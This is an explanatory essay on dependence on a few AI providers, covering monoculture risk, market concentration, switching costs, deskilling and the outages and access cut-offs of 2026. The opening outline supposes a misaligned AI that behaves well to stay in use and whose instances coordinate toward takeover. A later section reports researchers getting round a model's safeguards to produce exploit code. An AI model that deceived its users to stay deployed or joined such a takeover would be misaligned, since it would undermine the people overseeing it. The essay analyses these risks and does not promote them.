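# Dependence on a few AI providers: single points of failure, takeover and long-run lock-in

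## The argument in outline

When many firms, public bodies and armed forces hand work to AI systems from the same few companies, a fault in one system can affect all its users at once. Anyone who gains control of that system can also reach all of them. Some researchers also argue that this dependence would make a takeover easier, in which AI systems or a small group using them seize decisive power over a state or the world, and that the result could last for a very long time. Others think that a few well-guarded suppliers are safer than many careless ones.

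Suppose a hospital, a bank and a ministry in one country all use AI systems. The hospital uses one to rank referrals by urgency, the bank to flag suspicious payments, and the ministry to check benefit claims. The three organisations have no dealings with one another and bought their software from different firms, but all three products send their questions to the same language model, which a single company trained and runs in its own data centres. A company that trains AI models or serves them to others is called a provider. The model is the trained system itself, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. The provider can run thousands of copies of the model from one set of weights, and each running copy is called an instance. The hospital and the bank therefore use different instances of the same model. Concentration is high when a few providers, models or data centres supply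 most of the use, as they would if most organisations in the country were in the same position.

Now suppose the provider ships an update that makes the model misread dates. On the same morning, urgent referrals are ranked too low, legitimate payments are blocked and valid claims are rejected. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once from one shared cause. They would call the model a single point of failure if it went down completely and stopped everything that relies on it. How much harm follows depends on what the three institutions can fall back on. If the hospital still employs people who can rank referrals, the failure is a nuisance. If it has let them go and no other supplier can step in within days, the hospital is in brittle dependence, which means it relies on a system that can fail suddenly and that nobody can replace in time to prevent serious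 harm.

Besides mistakes like the date bug, another worry is that the model works very well but is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system would have a reason to behave well as long as doing so kept it in use at the hospital, the bank and the ministry.

### Six claims

To get from a bad morning at three institutions to a permanent change in who holds power, the argument needs six claims.

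1. A few providers, with a few models, supply most of the use.
2. Organisations that rely on them gradually lose the staff, skills and alternatives they would need in order to stop.
3. Failures are shared. A fault in one model hits everyone who uses it, and models from rival providers tend to err in similar ways.
4. An agent could exploit this, whether a misaligned AI system or a person who controls one.
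5. The agent's instances, or its human followers, could act together well enough to turn many separate footholds into a takeover.
6. Whoever came out on top could make the outcome permanent.

Concentration and shared failure are claims about the present. One can count providers and watch their customers fail together, although how often and how badly this happens is open to dispute. Reliance is partly a claim about the present, because switching supplier already has costs, but a hospital that could not function at all without its model is mostly a prediction. Exploitation on the scale of a takeover, coordination among the exploiters and permanence are forecasts. Nobody has observed them, so the evidence for them is indirect.

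A reader who gave each of the six claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the sixth power). The figure of 80 is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how someone can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. The early claims don't depend on the later ones, so the hospital has a problem with its referrals even if no AI system ever seeks power. A society might also drift, without anyone seizing power, into a future it cannot leave, in which case the argument doesn't need the claims about exploitation and coordination.

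### Accident, exploitation and permanence

Outages and takeovers are different risks, though they are easy to conflate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in a series of reviews that followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes in a single sentence how one model could influence decisions across many organisations in ways that are "benign, subtle, inadvertent, or deliberately exploited", but these possibilities need different evidence.

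Nobody times an accidental fault such as a date bug, hides it from engineers or obstructs its repair, so past faults are a fair guide to future ones, and ordinary backups help. An adversary, however, can wait until the backups are at their weakest. A provider's good record on outages is therefore poor evidence about what a hostile agent could do with the same customers. Similarly, an outage that stops three institutions for a day shows that they are exposed, but not whether anyone could steer them.

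Whether the damage is permanent is another separate question. It depends on the condition of the institutions afterwards and whether anything stops people from rebuilding them. Criminals might control the ministry's system for a week and then lose it, while a flood might destroy records for good without any criminals being involved. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, combines these ideas in the term "correlated automation failure", which means many automated systems failing together, possibly beyond recovery.

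The word "lock-in" can cause a similar confusion. Vendor lock-in means that switching provider costs more than it seems worth. A bank whose software, procedures and staff training all fit one provider's model is locked in this way, but it can leave if it spends enough. Long-run lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely, and it may be irreversible. Vendor lock-in could contribute to long-run lock-in by making reliance hard to undo. But firms have lived with vendor lock-in for decades without any apparent effect on the far future, so "lock-in" on its own is best kept for the long-run sense.

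### The quarrel over software monoculture

The worry about identical systems is much older than today's AI models. In September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group with a record of criticising Microsoft, published a paper by seven security specialists. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of one operating system had become a danger to society. By one market estimate they cited, Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They borrowed a word from farming for this, monoculture: plant one variety everywhere and one blight can take the whole crop. (In writing on AI the word means a state in which many decision-makers use the same model, or models similar enough to err together.)

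Geer and colleagues argued that an attack on computers threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as airport flight control, or if it cascades from machine to machine. Money and trained staff can protect the unique targets, but cascades are harder to stop when machines are alike. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copied themselves across networks, spread easily because nearly all computers had the same holes. Redundancy protects against random breakdowns but not against cascades, because a spare computer with the same flaw falls to the same attack. They saw diversity as the remaining defence, but thought Microsoft's customers could not choose it freely because the tight coupling of Windows and Office made leaving so costly ("user-level lock-in", in the vendor sense). They wanted governments to require that no operating system exceed 50 per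 cent of the installed base in any critical industry or in government itself.

One of the paper's weaker parts was its suggestion that Microsoft's systems would contain 15 to 35 times as many flaws as their competitors'. That estimate came from roughly squaring the relative volume of code, on a rule of thumb about complexity, and not from a count of flaws. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, pointed out that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team involved Linux or open-source products, and that any popular system attracts attackers. Neither point contradicts the thesis of Daniel Geer, the lead author, who told the same outlet that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

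Other critics objected to the remedy. In *Monoculture*, an exchange with Geer in a 2003 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardise their aircraft, even though one design defect could ground the fleet, because a varied fleet costs more to buy, run and maintain. In a 2004 debate covered in eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued that two operating systems would be useless and the world would need millions, because Slammer had measurably slowed the internet by infecting a tiny fraction of one per cent of its machines. Bradner (2004), who had given monoculture warnings himself, came to think them "accurate but irrelevant" because, although ten vendors would cut the share of machines at risk to about a tenth, no organisation could find more than about three.

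Schneier, one of the original seven, still held in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that monoculture was dangerous, but he found three flaws in the analysis. First, computers that run the same software differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts guarding one system may do better than less skilled staff guarding two. Third, two varieties are "little better than one"; South America, by comparison, has hundreds of varieties of potato. Geer had also shifted somewhat by 2007. In *The Evolution of Security*, published in ACM Queue, he granted that identical machines are easier to manage, and he cited simulations in which the risk of general collapse rose sharply once about 40 per cent of computers were alike. If that threshold is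 right, the 50 per cent cap of 2003 was too loose.

The dispute lacked a way to say which dangers sameness increases. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, provided one by distinguishing three kinds of attack. The report, written with Ken Birman, covered a workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning near-identical desktops for everyone. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and a monoculture reduces them because experts can get one standard set-up right. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse. Trust attacks exploit the assumption that another machine on the network is friendly, and diverse systems can increase the risk that one compromised machine gives access to the rest. The participants believed configuration errors were the main weakness at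 the time but had no data to confirm it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the usual view "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity (random changes to each copy's internals that leave its function intact) is a sensible defence.

### From operating systems to AI models

Only some of this carries over to AI. Bradner's complaint applies almost unchanged, because few companies can build a leading model. Schneier's point about local variety applies in part. The hospital and the bank surround the model with different instructions, permissions and human checks, so the same flaw need not do the same damage in both places, but both still rely on the same model. Contagion matters less than it did in 2003, because both systems can fail at once without one infecting the other. Repairs can also reach users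 faster. When Slammer struck, the patch against it was six months old, but too few people had installed it. A provider that hosts its own model can fix or break it for every customer in an afternoon.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the farming analogy from computer security to algorithms that screen people for jobs and loans. It finds that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock that hits all its users at once. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own ranking or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than that ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the next name on the same list, instead of judging the remaining candidates independently. Under certain conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is a level of accuracy at which each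 firm does best by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off on average if neither had.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market with shared advice. It finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. All of these mathematical results concern the quality of ordinary decisions, so they are relevant to whether failures are shared but have little bearing on takeover.

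The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains the closest thing to an official statement on AI concentration, a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It attributes the concentration to the large up-front cost of building a leading model, economies of scale and the user data that established companies collect. It warns that a problem in one widely used model could leave finance and healthcare open to systemic failure, and notes that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such failures.

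A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) moved the subject to its chapter on risk management, listing it among the difficulties that institutions face in coordinating. The report says that widespread reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". A few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of users in total, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The accompanying figure is only indirect evidence of this reliance, because it shows where models come from rather than how many customers depend on each. It attributes 64.5 per cent of the notable models developed in 2024 to the United States and 24.2 per cent to China.

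Bengio and colleagues add that models from separate developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This gives some support to the claim that models can fail in the same way even when an organisation buys them from two providers.

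In this passage, the 2026 review mostly describes what can or may happen, without estimating how likely it is, and it covers faults and vulnerabilities, not anyone seizing power. It does say that wider adoption since the previous edition has increased the number of places where things can go wrong. It also says that problems are hard to fix once a model is in service, because the repair disrupts the organisations that depend on it.

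## How reliance on a few AI providers forms and why it is hard to undo

A leading AI model costs a lot to develop but little to copy. The provider pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers before it has customers, and this cost is about the same however many customers it gets. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a provider with 1,000 business customers has to recover $1 million from each, while a provider with 100,000 has to recover only $10,000 from each. Providers also pay to answer each question, so size doesn't make a provider unbeatable, but a newcomer that wants to match the leaders starts with a much higher development cost per customer.

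*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Computing capacity is similarly expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for space in its data centres (TechCrunch, cited in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*).

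Matching a leading AI model later costs less than building it first. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scores 149.7, apparently with about a fiftieth of the training computation. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok's computation speculative, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that high fixed costs are a much bigger barrier to matching today's leading models than to matching last year's.

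### Concentration at each layer

An AI service depends on a chain of suppliers, with the fewest at the earliest stages. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took roughly 70 per cent of contract chipmakers' revenue in mid-2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce, and had a larger share of the most advanced chips. Analysts usually estimated that Nvidia, which designs chips and has TSMC make them, took 80 per cent or more of the revenue from data-centre AI chips in 2024 and 2025. That figure somewhat overstates Nvidia's share because it leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use.

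Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing time. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 cloud market decision that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 per cent of UK customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Shares of the model market are harder to measure because the providers publish little. Menlo Ventures, in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models that year, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo invests in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey of American firms, so its ranking of the three is less reliable than the general finding that there are three large suppliers.

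The tools people use directly are more varied, but many of them pass users' questions on to another company's model. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI help, sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others alongside its own.

Economists commonly summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give

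40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in this example contributes more than half of the total with well under half of the sales. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the three largest model providers alone contribute 2,770, and the full index cannot exceed about 2,900, however the remaining 12 per cent is divided.

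The answer depends heavily on how one defines the market. Suppose the hospital, the bank and the ministry from the earlier example make up the whole market and spend equal amounts. Each bought from a different software firm, so the index for tools is 3,333. All three products run on the same model, so the index for models is 10,000. A competition authority that looked only at the software firms would miss their shared dependence on one model, and even rival models may share data centres. The index also doesn't measure whether customers could leave or how often the leaders change places.

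### Turnover at the frontier

A concentrated market can still be contested, and the leading AI companies often overtake each other. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no model since then has stayed on top for 100 days. Epoch AI found that 17 models held the top place in turn from February 2024 to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

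The lead in Epoch AI's index has passed between companies less often than The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests. The article reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch AI counted models, so the total includes times when a company replaced its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 then led for another 98, which added a change to the count even though OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's models also led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days late in 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Globaïa, an outside group working from the same index, counts 12 changes between companies over a somewhat longer period.

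Even those changes should be interpreted with some care, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, including some within its margin of error. Counting only clear leads would make several of them moderately longer. But if the top models are too close to separate, a customer gives up little by choosing the second or third. The economist Brad DeLong, in the blog post *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, took the fall in the leader's margin over the rest, from 26 to 6 per cent, as a sign that models are becoming a commodity and that the market is not winner-take-all.

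According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Customers who want a frontier model can choose among several companies, but all of them are subject to the US government, whose orders cut customers off in June 2026.

Open-weight models are a different kind of alternative, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot later take them away. Estimates put the best of them three to four months behind the best closed models on average since 2023. The gap looks wider in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 152.7 in Epoch AI's table, and Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.4 seven months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely,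 so the comparison is weak evidence. Either way, the lag is short compared with the years that a large organisation takes to redesign its work. Few businesses have switched, however. Menlo estimated that open-weight models made up about 11 per cent of enterprise use in 2025, so for now they are more a backup than a working alternative. Running them also takes chips and engineers, and a hospital that has neither would have to pay outside suppliers for both.

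Prices have also fallen steeply, which is hard to reconcile with a cartel. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, and customers can't always stay at one level.

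### Why early choices persist

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard economic explanation of why customers can be stuck with a provider even when rivals are nearly as good and prices are falling. Arthur's "lock-in" concerns technologies and markets, so it is closer to vendor lock-in than to long-run lock-in.

Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, and customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone benefits when earlier customers have made the same choice, because use brings improvements, trained staff and compatible products. Suppose hospitals get 10 units of value from A and 7 from B, banks get 7 from A and 10 from B, and each earlier customer of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first, everyone buys the technology they prefer. But if enough hospitals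 happen to arrive early, A might have six customers to B's two. The next bank would then get 7 + 6 = 13 from A and 10 + 2 = 12 from B, so it buys A even though it would otherwise prefer B. Every later customer also buys A, because each sale widens its lead. In this example, a lead of four customers is permanent, and one technology reaches it after only 16 arrivals on average. Nobody can predict which one, because it depends on the order in which customers happen to arrive.

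The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first customer and gains 1 for every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten users. Each customer picks A because it is worth more at the time. With more than thirty users, B would have been worth more than A with the same number, but customers never discover this because none of them choose B.

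The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied, most fully in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that someone can profit by preventing such a mistake. If B will become the more valuable product, its owner can sell it cheaply to the first thirty customers and earn the money back from later ones. Customers can also look ahead and join early. They argue that true failures are rare, meaning cases where people stay with a product even though they know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost. They had already disputed the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard.

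The objection partly holds for AI. The companies that own the models have a great deal of capital and sell cheaply to win customers. Customers can also choose again, whereas in Arthur's model each chooses only once. And OpenAI's early lead did not keep it ahead. Menlo estimates that its share of business spending fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40.

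Still, Liebowitz and Margolis were asking whether customers end up with the wrong product, and a society can rely too heavily on one product even when it is the right one. Every hospital might choose the best model available, at a fair price and with full information, and a failure in that model would then disrupt all of them at once. No hospital bears the extra risk that its choice creates for the others, so the owner of a rival model cannot charge for reducing that risk. Geer and colleagues had this sort of harm in mind when they asked governments to cap Windows' market share.

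The fall in OpenAI's share may also exaggerate how readily customers switch providers. In a Menlo survey published in mid-2025, only 11 per cent of teams building on language models had switched provider in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. In a market that doubles every few months, new customers and projects can change providers' shares even if most existing projects stay with the same provider. In cloud computing, a more mature market, the Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of British customers switched each year.

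### What switching involves

For simple uses, moving a piece of software from one model to another often means changing only one line, the name of the model to which it sends requests. A firm that has built more around the model has more to redo. Its staff have worded their prompts (instructions to the model) by trial and error to suit one model. Its agents, programs in which the model takes actions as well as answering, depend on how that model calls other software. It may have paid for fine-tuning, which is extra training on its own examples, and the result usually stays with the provider. The firm must also check the new model's work. A ministry that moves its benefit claims to a new model, for example, must find out which claims the new model gets wrong, because its errors will differ from the old model's.

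Providers regularly force a milder version of this on their customers by retiring old models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide on a technical blog, describes a typical case. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and several related models from its API, the interface through which customers' software reaches a model. After 11 December 2026, a program that still requests them gets an error message, and fine-tuned versions stop working the same day. The replacements differ in small ways that can break working code. For instance, a program that set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "minimal" needs a new setting, because the suggested successors to the smaller models don't accept that one.

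Models also differ in price. A firm that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets back 100 million pays $450, at the listed rates of 25 cents per million tokens in and $2 per million out. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5, which would raise the monthly bill to $1,500. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, would lower it to $150, if it is good enough for the firm's needs. The market price of a given ability may be falling, but this firm has to spend engineers' time to benefit, and it pays more than three times as much if it just follows the recommendation.

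When Google retires some models, it instead sends customers' requests to newer ones. According to TecAdmin's calendar *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), this applies to two older Gemini models from 1 December 2026. The customer's code keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost can change. This is convenient for a firm that just wants to keep operating, but a hospital that had tested the old model on its own referrals would then rely on one it may not have tested.

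These retirements are evidence that organisations can change models, since they do so every year or so, mostly without public incident. But the easiest move is to the same provider's next model, which keeps the same account, contract and interface, so a customer can become very practised at these moves and still be unable to leave the provider. Customers also get six months' notice of a retirement, and an organisation that can migrate in that time may be in serious trouble if it has only six hours.

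### Lost skill

An organisation that stops using one AI provider can switch to another or go back to having people do the work, but people lose skills that they don't use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. Afterwards the centres did some examinations with the system and some without. The study compares how well doctors did in unassisted examinations in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

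The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 per cent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

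Something other than loss of skill might explain the study's result. The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at those centres over the winter could have contributed. Workload is one candidate, since the centres performed about 1,380 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Doctors using the system also found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. Loss of skill alone would not obviously produce that, but tired doctors or lower-risk patients could. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or whether doctors recover once they practise without AI again.

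A newer experiment had a stronger design but looked at learning instead of forgetting. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who handed the work over to it. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so commercial interest would, if anything, have pushed them towards a result more favourable to AI. One short session can't establish what happens over a career, but it does suggest that an organisation could run short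 of human skill without anyone forgetting anything, because experienced staff retire and their replacements never learned.

Aviation has the longest record of how automation affects people's skills, and it's less bleak. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation step by step. The pilots' manual skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or noticing that an instrument had failed. A hospital whose model starts to misread dates would depend most on its staff's ability to notice the errors.

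Leaving an AI provider becomes less worthwhile as a customer loses the skill to do the work itself. Suppose a bank's fraud team does work worth 80 units a year, so the bank adopts an AI service once the service is worth more than that. Five years later, the few staff who remain could deliver only 50. If the value of the service then drops to 60, the bank keeps it, although it would never have adopted a service worth 60 when it had its full team. Going back makes sense only if the service falls below 50, and by then the bank might well wish it had kept its team.

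Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build this asymmetry into a mathematical model of financial markets. Investors choose between AI-driven and human judgement, and fund managers feel pressure to do what their peers do. When this pressure passes a threshold, the share of AI users jumps. Human judgement then decays from disuse, so the pressure has to fall below a second, lower threshold before people return to human judgement. Meng and Chen prove that the two thresholds are the same for a standard class of models in which human skill stays fixed. They concede that other slow-moving forces, such as constraints on borrowing, could have an effect similar to that of skill decay.

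Meng and Chen also estimate how much heavy adoption increases extreme losses. These losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r rises with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of the AI systems' signals and the strength of the feedback from their predictions to prices. Using the holdings that 10,957 American institutional investors reported from 2013 to 2024, they put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. These estimates rely on a good deal of inference. For example, they infer that about 70 per cent of investors use AI because their portfolios have converged, but portfolios can converge for other reasons. The claim about the two thresholds is more secure because it assumes only that unused skill decays, but how far apart the thresholds are in any real industry is unknown.

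### When a provider or government withdraws access

Several events in 2026 tested how dependent customers had become. The most recent began when SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said its experience with Musk's other companies meant it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided. Until 12 November, existing models would keep working, but Cursor would get no new ones.

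The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access and, according to Clubic, set no new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement under which the product, by now called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the newest ones. The agreement also included stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither side disclosed the financial terms (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). It hasn't explained why it changed its mind about trusting SpaceX.

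Cursor would probably have coped without OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of the tool's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), or of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Anthropic promptly said that it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Individual developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, though Tom's Guide notes that this would not have restored OpenAI's models in automatic completion, background agents or scheduled automations, the features with the least human involvement. Cursor had built its product around a choice of models, and a company that relied on OpenAI for 95 per cent of its traffic would have been hit much harder.

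On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners in cyberdefence. On 12 June it received an export-control directive from the US government, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) traced to the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, without giving customers notice.

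The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on sale, including a rival's, could do the same things in the company's tests. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, and it still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the aim of those weeks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of about 18 days. Some American organisations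 had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

The disruption seems to have been mild. Customers had had Fable 5 for three days, too short a time to lay off staff or rebuild a business around it, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for three years would be more disruptive. Buying from a second American provider might not prevent that disruption, because the same government can restrict both companies even if their engineering is independent. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

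A government can also stop using a provider's products. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. Trump told most agencies to stop at once, but gave those that relied on the products more heavily, including the Department of Defense, six months to phase them out. The length of the phase-out may reflect politics as much as engineering. Even so, Trump allowed it although he wanted Anthropic gone immediately and several rivals were eager to replace it.

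## How rival AI services fail together through shared infrastructure

Buying from two AI providers gives a customer some protection if one withdraws access, but a technical fault can still stop both at once. Rival providers may rent space in the same data centres, use the same cloud companies or send traffic over the same networks. Customers often can't tell how much two providers share until something breaks, and sometimes they can't tell even after an outage.

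### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, services from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI failed within about 90 minutes of each other. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

Anthropic confirmed a raised error rate on three of its models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, from xAI (by then part of SpaceX), went down at about 6:30 and stayed down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI said that a routing error began at about 7:43 and kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It had a fix in place at about 8:17, but its status page later recorded more errors, according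 to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's outage ended at 9:16, OpenAI's at 9:55 and Grok's at about 10:05.

SpaceX traced Grok's failure to an outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but did not disclose what caused the outage. It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers, without naming them. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because ITPro had reported in May that it would rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis.

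Memphis is the most likely explanation for Claude's failure, given the timing and the lease, though Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue". IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude's users got "overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of computers. But users had got the same errors during an outage of similar length on 24 August, which IsDown logged under the same title, so the errors don't point to Memphis in particular. From the apology alone, we know that one data centre failed and affected at least one company besides its owner.

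OpenAI has no such link to Memphis. People first suspected a failure at a cloud or network company that all three providers used. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

Some users on X suggested instead that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This guess is reasonable, because OpenAI failed more than an hour after the others and programmers who had lost Claude's coding tool had an obvious reason to try Codex. But OpenAI blamed routing, and ChatGPT's users reported "404" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A 404 error normally means that a server can't find a page, not that it is too busy. OpenAI also had about 900 million weekly users, according to The Next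 Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), so only a very large influx would have raised its load by much. Both explanations could be partly right if engineers changed the routing to cope with a surge. OpenAI's traffic in the hour before 7:43 would settle the question, but the users who suggested an overload gave no traffic figures.

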